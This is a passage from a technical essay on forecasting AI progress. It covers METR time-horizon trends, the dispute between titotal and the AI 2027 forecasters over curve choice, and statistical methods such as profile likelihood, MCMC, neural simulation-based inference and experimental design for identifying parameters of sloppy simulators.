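A year later, the model with the longest 50% horizon was Claude Opus 4.6. Figures in a March study by METR (2026) imply that its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes. The same study found that reasonable alternative methods can up to double recent models' 80% horizons, which would put Opus 4.6 at up to 140 minutes. The exponential with a seven-month doubling time gives 49 minutes, which is below the range of 70 to 140. The other three curves fall within it, although their highest forecast after three years is more than a thousand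 times their lowest. The comparison is rough, because METR enlarged its set of tasks and corrected its calculations during the year.

### titotal's critique

*AI 2027* appeared in April 2025 with a simulation of when AI could do the work of the best human coders. The forecasters gave about 40% of the weight to a superexponential curve and about 40% to an exponential one. They then sped up growth to account for AI's help with research, so even the "exponential" curve grew faster than exponentially. The computational physicist titotal examined the code and objected to the superexponential curve and the arguments for it.

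The clearest demonstration came from fitting two curves, each with three parameters, to METR's 11 data points. The first was the superexponential curve, refitted with D at 4.6 months and α at 8.4%. In the second, the logarithm of the horizon was a quadratic function of time. The two fits were almost indistinguishable, but by 2030 the first curve predicted an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

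titotal then drew six curves and recorded when each would reach the horizon that the *AI 2027* forecasters thought necessary. Nikola Jurkovic had set this at a month and a half of human work and Eli Lifland at ten years.

| Curve | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential, each doubling 20% faster | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* superexponential, including AI's help with research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
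| Exponential at the 2024–2025 rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Logarithm of the horizon quadratic in time | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Sigmoid with a maximum of 10 hours | never | never |

This is weaker evidence of equifinality than the pair of fitted curves, because some of the six fit only if the forecaster dismisses the early data points. titotal acknowledges this and endorses none of the six. But a forecaster can easily find reasons to dismiss the early points. The oldest models had horizons of a few seconds, and companies may have changed how they train AI since then.

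Another objection was that the date when the horizon becomes infinite, D/α, does not depend on the starting horizon. A reader of the forecast changed the starting value in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for superhuman coding was still in 2026.

### The forecasters' reply

The *AI 2027* forecasters rejected most of the critique but paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. The most important mistake was in how the code calculated AI's effect on research speed. The forecasters had estimated that AI multiplied research speed by about 1.1 in 2025, and Lifland expected a multiplier of 8.5 by the time AI matched the best coders. The code interpolated between these multipliers on a logarithmic scale, which gives 3.06 at the halfway point. For early enough dates, the same rule gives a multiplier below 1, which would mean AI had slowed research down. The forecasters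 had meant to interpolate the gain above 1, from 0.1 to 7.5, in the same way, which gives a halfway multiplier of 1.87.

Correcting this delayed the median date by nine months. That correction, changes prompted by another critic, and some of the forecasters' own changes together moved the median with Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of superhuman coding by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

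The correction also changed which curve fitted the historical horizons better. Before it, the exponential curve fitted them fairly well and the superexponential curve poorly. Fixing the mistake made the superexponential curve fit much better and the exponential one worse. The forecasters said this was largely luck, since they had not checked either curve against the past before publishing.

The forecasters agreed that many curves fit the data, and defended the superexponential one on theoretical grounds. An AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, so the trend must bend upwards before AI reaches that point, if it ever does. The argument is reasonable if such an AI is possible, but it doesn't show when the bend starts or how sharp it is. Their value for α rested mainly on intuition.

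They replied to the point about the 15 nanoseconds by saying that how easy a doubling is depends on how capable AI already is, so someone who lowers the starting horizon (H₀) should also lengthen the first doubling time (D). That is fair, but it means that H₀ and D should vary together, whereas the simulation drew D at random and kept H₀ fixed at 15 minutes.

### Five years from one assumption

The dispute carried over to the group's next simulator, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, which include superexponential growth, put the full automation of coding in 2029. Switching to a pure exponential and keeping his other settings delays it to 2034. If the horizon doubles every four months, as it seemed to be doing by late 2025, the pure exponential gives 2030.

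Kokotajlo doubts that the other settings should stay the same. The horizon that AI needs to replace a coding staff is a guess, and a forecaster who rejects superexponential growth probably has a different view of what a long horizon means. The five-year delay comes from changing only one assumption, and a forecaster who also revised the required horizon could get a different date.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports a wider range, with the parameter for how much easier each doubling becomes potentially moving the date from 2028 to 2049. METR's model is easier to check because it has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. But it can't remove the disagreement about the curve, which comes from the lack of data on long horizons.

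### How firm are the data points?

The curves pass through estimates that depend on an equation of their own. METR gives each AI model about 230 tasks and assumes that its chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is

1/(1 + (t/h)^b),

where h is the 50% horizon and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On very short tasks this formula predicts almost certain success. Real AI models sometimes fail them anyway, and even a few such failures force the fit towards a lower b. The flatter curve then crosses 50% at a longer task length and 80% at a shorter one.

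As a result, an AI model's 50% horizon can fall when its results improve. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. The table shows the effects of this and other changes.

| Method | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard fit | 12 hours |
| No failures on tasks under 15 minutes | 9 hours |
| Same b for all AI models | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
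| Correction for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the correction | 5 hours 20 minutes |

METR also tested how well different formulas predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. The version with the same b for all AI models did best, and it gives Opus 4.6 a horizon about 30% shorter than the standard estimate. METR notes that most of these alternatives stay within the published confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction. It considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of formula.

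If growth is exponential, these differences change the forecast dates only a little. A horizon that doubles every four months grows from 5 hours 20 minutes to 12 hours in less than five months. The differences affect the shape of the curve more, because most of the corrections lower the newest horizons and barely change the older ones. For example, horizons of 2, 4 and 12 hours at equal intervals suggest that growth is accelerating. If a correction halves only the last figure, the series becomes 2, 4 and 6 hours, which suggests that growth is slowing.

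METR had already found that a mistake in its code made every curve too flat, which exaggerated recent models' 50% horizons. Fixing it lowered those horizons by up to 20%. One of the original time-horizon paper's main authors wrote in a METR note on the method's limits (2026) that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

### A sigmoid forecast

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) disputes METR's argument that its data showed no sign of an inflection point. The paper separates the capabilities of base models from those that come from training AI to reason, and gives each its own inflection point. For base models, growth started to slow just after September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. For reasoning, the inflection point was near but still ahead. The paper concludes that capabilities will soon level off.

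The sigmoid version of the paper's model had much smaller errors than the versions with the other two growth curves, and smaller errors than METR's exponential. The paper concedes that the comparison with METR isn't rigorous, because its own model has more parameters. A close fit to past data is also weak evidence for a plateau that the data have not reached. As with GATE's maximum for software efficiency, the data can't determine a sigmoid's maximum until shortly before the inflection point.

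titotal found this problem in another part of the *AI 2027* forecast. The forecasters had fitted a sigmoid to AI scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, to estimate when AI would reach 1.5, their figure for the best human performance. When titotal let the fit choose the maximum, the result was that AI had nearly reached it already. The forecasters had instead assumed a maximum of 2.0, and reported that any value between 1.75 and 2.25 gave similar dates. But a maximum of 1.4 would have meant that AI never matched the best human.

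METR's measurements continued to rise after the sigmoid forecast. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), METR's plot, which ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026, shows an exponential increase. That counts against a plateau before spring 2026. It does not refute the forecast, because the forecast had placed the inflection for reasoning in the near future, and a sigmoid looks much like an exponential before its inflection.

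A simple sigmoid in the horizon itself would be easier to refute. At the inflection the horizon is already half of its maximum, so it can't double again. If a forecaster fits a sigmoid whose inflection has already passed, and the horizon later grows fourfold, that sigmoid was wrong.

### What later data can reject

The fastest forecasts have already failed or very nearly failed. With Jurkovic's central settings, the *AI 2027* superexponential curve reached a month and a half of work, or roughly 250 working hours, by mid-2026. In March 2026 the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was about 70 minutes, so reaching 250 hours by mid-2026 would have taken almost eight doublings in about three months. The AI Futures Project had noticed the shortfall by December 2025, and attributed 0.6 years of the delay in its new forecast to 80% horizons growing more slowly than its earlier central settings implied.

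A good measurement in early 2027 could narrow the choice further. The four curves that started at 15 minutes predict horizons of 2.7 to 38 hours after two years. If a forecaster accepts any curve within a factor of two of the measured horizon, as a simple limit of acceptability, any measurement would rule out at least one of the four. A measurement of ten hours would rule out both the slow exponential and the superexponential.

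But this would reject particular parameter values without settling which type of curve is right, because forecasters can always keep their preferred curve by raising its plateau or delaying the date when it reaches infinity. A sigmoid with a maximum of 1,000 hours instead of ten gives ten hours after two years, the same as the exponential with a 4.5-month doubling time. With α at 2% instead of 10%, the superexponential curve stays close to the exponential over the first two years and reaches infinity after almost 19 years instead of less than four.

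METR's tasks may also be too short for such a measurement. In January, METR (2026) expanded its set to 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the length of the rest. None takes more than 30 hours. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described even the expanded set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best AI models were close to completing too many of the tasks for the set to measure further progress. An 80% horizon is shorter than a 50% horizon (about a tenth as long for Opus 4.6), so it stays within the range of the tasks for longer. But an 80% horizon of 38 hours would exceed the longest task.

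Longer tasks cost more to build, and timing people on them for comparison takes longer. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would have more or less given up measuring horizons by 2027. Forecasters might then be unable to tell whether horizons were still growing exponentially or shooting up towards infinity.

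## Finding the acceptable set and choosing data that narrow it

A forecaster who can't tell which parameter settings are right can still find the ones that fit the record and compare the forecasts they produce. GLUE does this with random draws, which works for a handful of parameters but not for dozens, because hardly any draws then land near a good fit. Statisticians have more efficient ways to search, and they can also calculate which new measurements would rule out the most settings, but those calculations assume that the simulator's equations are right.

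### Fits from many starting points

The modeller first runs an optimiser from several dozen starting points spread over the plausible ranges of the parameters, then compares the results. If the best fits all end at the same parameter values, there is probably a single region of parameter space that fits the record best. If they end at very different values with nearly the same misfit, the modeller has found equifinality.

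Results can also differ because the optimiser got stuck, which *Sloppiness* lists as a known problem with sloppy models. In the test with four exponentials described earlier, the least successful standard algorithm found the perfect fit in 8% of attempts. At that rate, 50 starting points give a 98% chance of at least one success. The modeller can usually recognise failed attempts by their higher misfit.

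### Profile likelihood

A list of good fits doesn't show how far each parameter can move before the fit breaks down. To find out, the modeller fixes one parameter at a chosen value, refits all the others, and records the best log-likelihood. Repeating this over a range of values gives the parameter's profile:

p(θᵢ) = max ln L(θ), taken over all parameters except θᵢ.

The refitting is essential because if the other parameters stay at their old values, they can't compensate, and the data seem to determine θᵢ much better than they do. Preston and colleagues explain that a profile with a completely flat top means structural non-identifiability, and one with a nearly flat top means practical non-identifiability. The usual 95% confidence interval contains every value of θᵢ whose profile log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum.

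In the research growth law, for example, suppose the true values are λ = β = 0.5 and a long period of steady growth has fixed their ratio r at 1. Research input then rises above its trend and stays there, and someone measures efficiency once a year for ten years with errors of 10%. The table shows how far the log-likelihood falls, ignoring random error, when the modeller fixes λ and refits β.

| Research input | λ fixed at 0.25 | λ fixed at 0.5 | λ fixed at 1 |
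|---|---|---|---|
| Stays on trend | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rises 20% above trend | 0.74 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Rises tenfold above trend | 173 | 0 | 146 |

The profile is flat in the first row. In the second row it has a peak, but both wrong values stay within the limit of 1.92. Halving the measurement errors would quadruple their drops from the peak to about 3 and rule both values out. A tenfold jump rules them out easily even with the original errors.

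A modeller can also profile a forecast. With a takeoff simulator, for example, they can require full automation of coding in 2030, refit every parameter under that condition, and check whether the fit to the record is still acceptable. Repeating this for other years gives the range of dates consistent with the record.

When a profile is flat, the modeller needs to know whether a longer record would help. *Diagnosing parameter unidentifiability in stochastic dynamics with an application to flocking models* (Kurita and Kori, 2026) proposes a test for models with random fluctuations. The test tracks the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix resembling the Fisher information matrix as the record gets longer. This eigenvalue grows in proportion to the record's length if the data can determine every parameter, and grows more slowly and fluctuates if they cannot. A steady but very slow rise means more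 data would help, though collecting enough would take impractically long.

Kurita and Kori applied the test to simulated data from ten models of flocking animals and found unidentifiable parameters in four. One of the interaction rules they tested had no redundant parameters in its equations, but its parameters became impossible to separate as the animals settled into an ordered flock. Steady growth has the same effect on λ and β. In both cases, a longer record of the same behaviour adds little, and the modeller needs a record of different behaviour.

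### Sampling whole settings

Profiles vary one quantity at a time, but a forecast needs complete parameter settings. Markov chain Monte Carlo produces a large sample of them. The algorithm proposes a small random step from the current setting. If the new setting fits better, the chain moves there. If the fit is worse by ΔSSE, the chain moves with probability exp(−ΔSSE/2σ²) and otherwise stays where it is. If the errors are Gaussian and the prior (the distribution describing the modeller's beliefs about the parameters before seeing the data) is uniform, a long enough chain visits each region in proportion to its likelihood. The modeller then runs the forecast with the settings the chain visited.

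Preston and colleagues say that this can take 10,000 or more runs of the simulator. Sloppy models tend to need many more, because their regions of good fit are long and thin. If a region is 1,000 times as long as it is wide, steps much larger than the width nearly always land outside it, so the chain has to take small ones. A random walk then needs about 1,000², or a million, small steps to cover the length. Stretching the proposed steps along the sloppy directions, which the Fisher information matrix identifies, can greatly reduce that number.

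Modellers usually run several chains from different starting points and check that they agree. Even chains that agree may all have missed a separate region, but starting them from the scattered good fits found earlier makes that less likely.

### Simulators without a usable likelihood

Some simulators include chance events, such as which firm goes bankrupt or when a nerve cell fires. To calculate the likelihood, a modeller would have to add up the probabilities of every sequence of chance events that could have produced the record, which is usually impossible. Approximate Bayesian computation avoids this calculation, but like GLUE, it rejects most of the parameter settings it tries. If a good fit requires each of eight parameters to be within a particular tenth of its range, only one random draw in 100 million succeeds.

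Gonçalves, Lueckmann and colleagues (2020), in *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*, use every run instead. They draw parameter settings from the prior and simulate a dataset with each. They then train a neural network to take a dataset and output a probability distribution over the parameters, with high probability on the setting that produced that dataset. Given the real record, the trained network outputs a distribution of plausible settings. If this distribution is too rough, the modeller can use it to choose settings for another round of simulations.

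Gonçalves and colleagues tested the method on a nine-parameter simulation of a cell in the visual cortex. The model describes the cell equally well if the light pattern the cell responds to is rotated by half a turn, so the correct distribution has several peaks. The network found these peaks, and its distribution matched the one from a Markov chain. A version of approximate Bayesian computation with the same number of simulations did not find the correct distribution.

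They also studied a small neural circuit that produces a rhythm in the digestive system of crustaceans. Widely separated settings of the circuit model produced the same rhythm, and the fit stayed good along paths connecting them. The parameters can compensate for one another continuously along such a path, whereas the peaks for the visual cell are different descriptions of the same pattern.

### Checking the search

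A basic check of a method is to simulate data with a known setting and see whether the method recovers it. Preston and colleagues recommend repeating this with many settings, because a method may work in one part of the parameter space and fail in another. The same trials can test the method's stated uncertainty, since correct 90% intervals should contain the true value in about 90% of trials.

Neural methods need a further check because training starts from random values. *Probabilistic inference of homonymous and heteronymous recurrent inhibition in human muscles* (2026) describes retraining each network with different random seeds. The results stayed similar overall but varied most where the parameter distributions were broad, so results for loose parameters are the most likely to change when someone repeats the analysis.

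Passing all these checks still doesn't show that the data determine the parameters of the real system. *Testing, not presuming, adequacy* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this point with a simulator of a Japanese market for second-hand luxury goods. Five parameters control the behaviour of simulated buyers, who choose brands independently of one another, guided by preference profiles that a language model wrote in advance. In one test with simulated data, four of the parameters had true values of 2.00, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.65, and the method returned 2.29, 0.35, 0.27 and 0.64.

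Shao and colleagues then applied the simulator to sales records from four parts of the real market, divided by store or online sales and by domestic or foreign buyers. They measured how far the real data were from the average simulated data, and set a threshold that 95% of the simulations stayed within. In all four parts, the real data's distance was 1.6 to 1.8 times the threshold. The clearest mismatch was in the average price level of the brands people bought. Adding a parameter for price level and widening two ranges reduced the distance to between 1.1 and 1.5 times the threshold, so the simulator still failed the test.

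Recovery tests miss such faults because the test data come from the simulator itself, so its equations are correct for those data. Passing the test therefore shows only that the search works, though a failure is informative, as it was for the climate model with 31 known parameters. Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues (2025) similarly caution in *G-Sim* that the theoretical guarantees of neural methods hold only if the simulator's structure is correct, and that these methods' uncertainty estimates do not include doubt about the structure.

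A modeller should therefore also run the simulator with the accepted settings and compare the output with the real record, including measurements not used in the fit. For a simulator of the luxury market, this kind of check revealed an error in the simulated number of brands that different buyers purchase, which none of the earlier tests had detected.

### Computing costs

The table shows roughly how much computation is needed for a simulator with 35 parameters and no random events, if the modeller estimates derivatives by changing one parameter at a time. The numbers of optimiser steps are illustrative.

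| Method | Simulator runs | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher information matrix at one setting | 70 | Two runs per parameter |
| Fits from 50 starting points | 90,000 | 50 steps per fit, 36 runs per step |
| Profiles of all 35 parameters | 126,000 | 20 values per parameter, 5 steps per refit |
| Markov chain | 10,000 to several million | Depends on the shape of the acceptable set |

At one second per run, the 50 fits take 25 hours on one processor. They are independent, so 50 processors could finish them in half an hour. A Markov chain is harder to speed up because each step depends on the previous one. Software that calculates derivatives automatically can reduce the computing time for fits and profiles, and a slow simulator may need an emulator.

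The amount of computation neural methods need depends on the problem. For each part of the luxury market, Shao and colleagues used about 5,000 simulations to fit a model with five or six parameters. The trained network can then analyse new datasets almost immediately, which makes recovery tests quick. They ran 400 for each part of the market. Markov chain Monte Carlo would have needed a new chain for every test.

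### When a prior makes a parameter look known

Bayesian methods combine the data with the prior. A narrow prior gives a narrow result even if the data contribute nothing. Suppose the prior for a parameter combination has a standard deviation of τ and the Fisher information matrix has an eigenvalue of μ in that direction. In the Gaussian case, the variance after fitting is

1/(μ + 1/τ²).

For a sloppy combination with μ = 0.01, the data alone leave a standard deviation of 10. If the prior has a standard deviation of 0.5, the posterior standard deviation is 0.499. A reader who sees only that figure might think the data had determined the combination well. For a stiff combination with μ = 100, the same prior gives a posterior standard deviation of 0.098, and nearly all of that precision comes from the data.

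Monsalve-Bravo, Lawson and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of sloppiness in model simulations*, show how misleading this can be in a standard model of enzyme reactions. The reaction speed is

v = kE[S]/(K + [S]),

where [S] is the concentration of the substance that the enzyme converts, E is the amount of enzyme, and k and K are constants. At high concentrations, v is close to kE, so measurements there determine the product kE and say nothing about K. Monsalve-Bravo and colleagues simulated five such measurements and gave K a narrow prior centred far from its true value. An analysis of the fitted distribution then ranked K as the best-known quantity in the model, although its value was wrong and came entirely from the prior.

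Plotting the prior and fitted distributions together shows the problem, because for K they almost coincide. The contraction, 1 minus the ratio of the fitted variance to the prior variance, summarises this comparison in one number. It is 0.0025 for the sloppy combination above and 0.96 for the stiff one.

The comparison has to cover combinations as well as single parameters. In the enzyme example, the data may hardly change the separate ranges of k and E while determining their product precisely. A parameter's range can also narrow a lot around a wrong value. In another simulated case, the data determined only the ratio kE/K, and the fit narrowed the range of k considerably but shifted it away from the true value to compensate for an error in E.

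For takeoff simulators, this comparison would often show no change. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, from the research organisation Forethought, draws its parameters from log-uniform distributions, which give equal probability to equal ratios. It assumes that software efficiency could still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI has automated AI research. This range strongly affects how large the forecast explosions can be, but no data from that period exist, so conditioning on today's record would leave it nearly unchanged. Using such a range is legitimate if readers can see that the data barely narrow it, which forecasters could show by printing the prior range, the fitted range and the contraction for every important parameter.

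### Can experiments pin down every parameter?

Once the modeller knows which parameter combinations are loose, they can look for data that would determine them. The Fisher information matrices of independent experiments add, so one experiment can constrain combinations that another leaves loose. Suppose one experiment gives an eigenvalue of 100 for the sum of two log-parameters and 0.01 for their difference, and a second experiment does the reverse. Together they give about 100 for both. Without the second experiment, reaching 100 for the difference would take 10,000 runs of the first.

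In *Sloppy models, parameter uncertainty, and the role of experimental design* (2010), Apgar and colleagues used this property to challenge the view that fitting could not determine the parameters of a sloppy model. They used the Cornell group's 48-parameter growth-factor model. As White and colleagues describe the study, a computer searched more than 160,000 possible experiments, which combined different doses of growth factors with blocked or overproduced proteins. It repeatedly added the experiment that most increased the smallest eigenvalue. Alone, each of the five chosen experiments would leave some parameters poorly determined, but together they would determine all 48 to within 10%.

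Apgar and colleagues only simulated these experiments. Their calculation assumes that the growth-factor model is exactly right, and White and colleagues asked what would happen if it were only a good approximation. In place of the real cell, they used a more detailed model with 70 parameters, which splits each enzyme reaction into separate steps. They chose its parameters so that the original model's simpler equations would be wrong by no more than 10% for any single reaction. They then used the detailed model to generate data for the five experiments and fitted the original model to those data.

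The original model could not fit the data. If measurement noise had been the only source of error, the sum of squared errors over the 7,000 data points, in units of the noise variance, would have been about 7,000, but it was never below 96,000. Typical errors were therefore almost four times as large as the noise, and the uncertainty of the parameters rose from about 10% to about 40%. That was still a large improvement for parameters that had been uncertain by up to a factor of a million. But while the same model had successfully forecast real experiments with loosely constrained parameters, its forecasts were now useless because their error bars covered almost the whole range of possible protein activity.

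The results of the five experiments depended on details that the simpler model left out. In the detailed model, about 60 parameter combinations now had effects larger than the noise, and the simpler model had only 48 parameters to reproduce them. Switching to the detailed model would have required another round of experiments, because the first five left some of its 70 parameters poorly constrained, and the new experiments might have exposed further omissions.

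A simulated cell is weak evidence about real ones, but White and colleagues also studied a case with real measurements. They modelled the survival of intestinal cells in mice after two unequal doses of radiation. A six-parameter model fitted to 19 experiments reproduced the finding that the order of the doses mattered. They then used the Fisher information matrix to choose nine more experimental conditions, and repeated seven experiments as a check. When they fitted the model to all 35 experiments, its estimated error rose from 0.76 to 2.0 times the measurement noise, and it no longer reproduced the effect of the order.

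Apgar and colleagues were right that the parameters of a sloppy model need not be loose. White and colleagues showed that determining them can make forecasts worse when the equations are approximate. They also suggest that many complex systems have no clear boundary between details that matter and details that don't, so no model of them could have both precise parameters and accurate forecasts. Two cases are not enough to establish that. Modellers can also use the poor fits to find where the equations need work.

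### Choosing experiments for a forecast

Gutenkunst and colleagues advise choosing an experiment by its purpose. To test the model's assumptions, a modeller should measure something the model forecasts with little uncertainty, because a wrong forecast would be hard to correct by adjusting parameters. To make an important forecast more certain, the modeller should choose the experiment that most reduces its variance. White and colleagues also favour this second approach, in which the modeller leaves irrelevant parameters loosely constrained and looks for measurements that depend on the same parameter combinations as the forecast.

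The calculation should cover the whole acceptable set if possible. *Trajectory-oriented Bayesian experiment design versus Fisher A-optimal design* (2012) compared two ways of choosing experiments, using a model of transport inside cells with 12 parameters, several of them sloppy. The method based on the Fisher information matrix depended on the best-fit setting, which was unreliable. The Bayesian method covered the full range of plausible settings and produced a larger reduction in the uncertainty of both forecasts and parameters. Both methods used data generated by the model itself, so the comparison does not test how well they work when the equations are wrong.

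Searching for experiments can take far more computing than fitting the model. With 48 parameters and two runs per parameter, calculating the matrix for one candidate experiment takes 96 runs, so a pool of 160,000 candidates would take about 15 million runs.

### Smaller models and their price

If no feasible experiment would determine a parameter, the modeller can remove it, most simply by fixing it at a reference value. The stepwise reduction that shrank the growth-factor model to 12 parameters is more careful. White and colleagues show an intermediate version with 18 parameters, all of which the data determine. Its eigenvalues span fewer than four orders of magnitude, compared with more than 16 for the full model.

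The smaller model is reliable only under conditions like those used to simplify it. A modeller with only the drizzle record could remove the drainage rate k from the tank model and write Q = cP. This fits the drizzle perfectly, but when the rain stops, it forecasts that the stream will dry up at once. Fixing k at a reference value would avoid that error but bring back the false certainty of point calibration.

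The same applies to the research growth law. Under steady growth it reduces to g = rn, which has one parameter and forecasts further steady growth well but can't represent a sudden tenfold rise in research. Preston and colleagues advise checking the fit, the forecasts and their uncertainty again after any reduction. For a takeoff simulator, the modeller has to make these checks under forecast conditions, because many parameters that current data constrain poorly are in the model to describe what happens after automation.

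### Searching for new kinds of behaviour

Economists have used stiff directions to search for behaviour that nobody has yet seen in a simulator. *Exploration of the Parameter Space in Macroeconomic Models* (Naumann-Woleske, Knicker and colleagues, 2021) uses Mark-0, an agent-based model that simulates an economy through the separate decisions of many firms. Depending on Mark-0's 14 parameters, unemployment can stay near zero, stay moderate, rise to 100%, or jump during repeated crises.

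A grid with two values for each parameter has 16,384 settings, and it could still miss a regime between those values. Naumann-Woleske and colleagues instead calculate how strongly the output responds to small parameter changes at the current setting, take a step in the stiffest direction, and repeat the calculation there. When they started from constant high unemployment, the stiffest directions pointed towards the nearest change of regime. The method found all the known kinds of unemployment behaviour in a few steps, as well as some that earlier studies had missed.

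Each step requires two runs per parameter for each random seed. With 14 parameters and 20 seeds, that is 560 runs, each covering 30,000 time steps. The number of runs grows linearly with the number of parameters, whereas a grid grows exponentially. *Navigating through Economic Complexity* (2024) reports that the method's computational advantage appears to increase with more parameters. The method could still miss a regime that begins only after a long move in a sloppy direction.

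A forecaster has to adapt this search, because moving in a stiff direction quickly spoils the fit to the record. The adapted search follows the direction in which the forecast changes most for a given loss of fit. In the notation of the variance formula, it moves along each eigenvector in proportion to sₖ/μₖ, the forecast's sensitivity divided by the eigenvalue. If the sensitivities are equal and the eigenvalues are 100 and 0.01, it moves 10,000 times as far in the sloppy direction as in the stiff one. The forecaster has to check the fit with the simulator after each step, because the formula is only accurate nearby. For the research growth law, this search would raise or lower λ and β together, keeping r almost constant, and would quickly find futures with much faster and much slower acceleration.

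### Experiments on AI research

For takeoff simulators, one of the most valuable experiments would measure how well labour can replace computing in AI research. Their results depend heavily on this elasticity of substitution, σ, which Whitfill and Wu estimated from company records at either 2.58 or about zero, depending on the equation. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes an Epoch AI post saying that there was no good estimate of how strongly the two inputs depend on each other. It also gives an example, corresponding to σ = 0.83, in which unlimited AI labour would speed up software progress only about 30-fold.

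Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are now the best way to improve the evidence. Company records can't easily separate the effects of computing power and research staff because firms choose both at once. An experimenter can vary one while holding the other fixed. For example, a laboratory could randomly assign different computing budgets to research teams of the same size and compare how much they improve an algorithm.

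The size of the change matters a lot. The table shows how much research a team would produce compared with a team on the full budget, using the production function from the previous section with equal weights on computing and labour.

| Computing budget | σ = 2.58 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 25% | 58% | 50% | 40% |
| 1% | 35% | 10% | 2% |

Cutting computing by 10% reveals almost nothing about σ, because the effect depends mainly on the weight given to computing, which is also unknown. A cut to a quarter might distinguish high values of σ from low ones if there are many teams, and a cut to a hundredth would make the difference obvious. The largest cut also gives the same ratio of labour to computing as a hundredfold increase in AI researchers with fixed hardware, so it is closest to the situation the simulators have to forecast if research output is proportional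 to the scale of both inputs.

Such an experiment would have weaknesses. Teams given a few weeks with little computing power might do worse than teams that had years to develop methods that need less of it, which would make σ look too low. Small projects may also need less computing power than research on frontier models, which would make σ look too high. Human teams may not use computing power in the same way as AI systems. The results might not fit the production function for any value of σ, but that would be useful to learn before relying on the simulators' forecasts.

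If a laboratory doubled both the researchers and the computing on randomly chosen projects, the immediate change in the rate of progress would give an estimate of λ, the returns to parallel effort. Following those projects as the easier improvements ran out would give information about β. Random selection would avoid the problem in the Stockfish data, where developers may have worked harder when success was near.

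Some important inputs can be narrowed without an experiment. In Tadepalli's ranking, growth in algorithmic efficiency contributed the most uncertainty about an explosion, and better measurements of existing models could reduce that uncertainty.

### Reporting the whole set

A forecast made this way should come with the test of fit, the prior ranges and the forecasts of all the settings that passed. In the growth law, for example, settings with λ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1 all still pass after research input has risen 20% above trend for ten years. Under these settings, a tenfold jump in research would raise efficiency to between 2.4 and 8 times its old path after five years, and to ten times in the long run under all three. Readers given only the middle setting's five-year figure of 4.6 would not see how much the settings disagree, and if they were warned only that the exponents are unknown, they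 would not learn that the long-run figure is the same for all three.

Forecasters should report results from rival equations separately. If a forecaster combines exponential and superexponential curves into one distribution, the median depends on the weight given to each curve, and the data do little to constrain those weights. With separate distributions, readers can apply their own weights.

Publishing the accepted settings, with the simulated history and forecast for each, also lets anyone update the set when METR measures a new time horizon. They can remove the settings that miss it by more than the stated limit, without running the simulator again. New runs are needed only when few settings are left. If none are left and a new search finds no replacements, either the equations or the stated limits are wrong.
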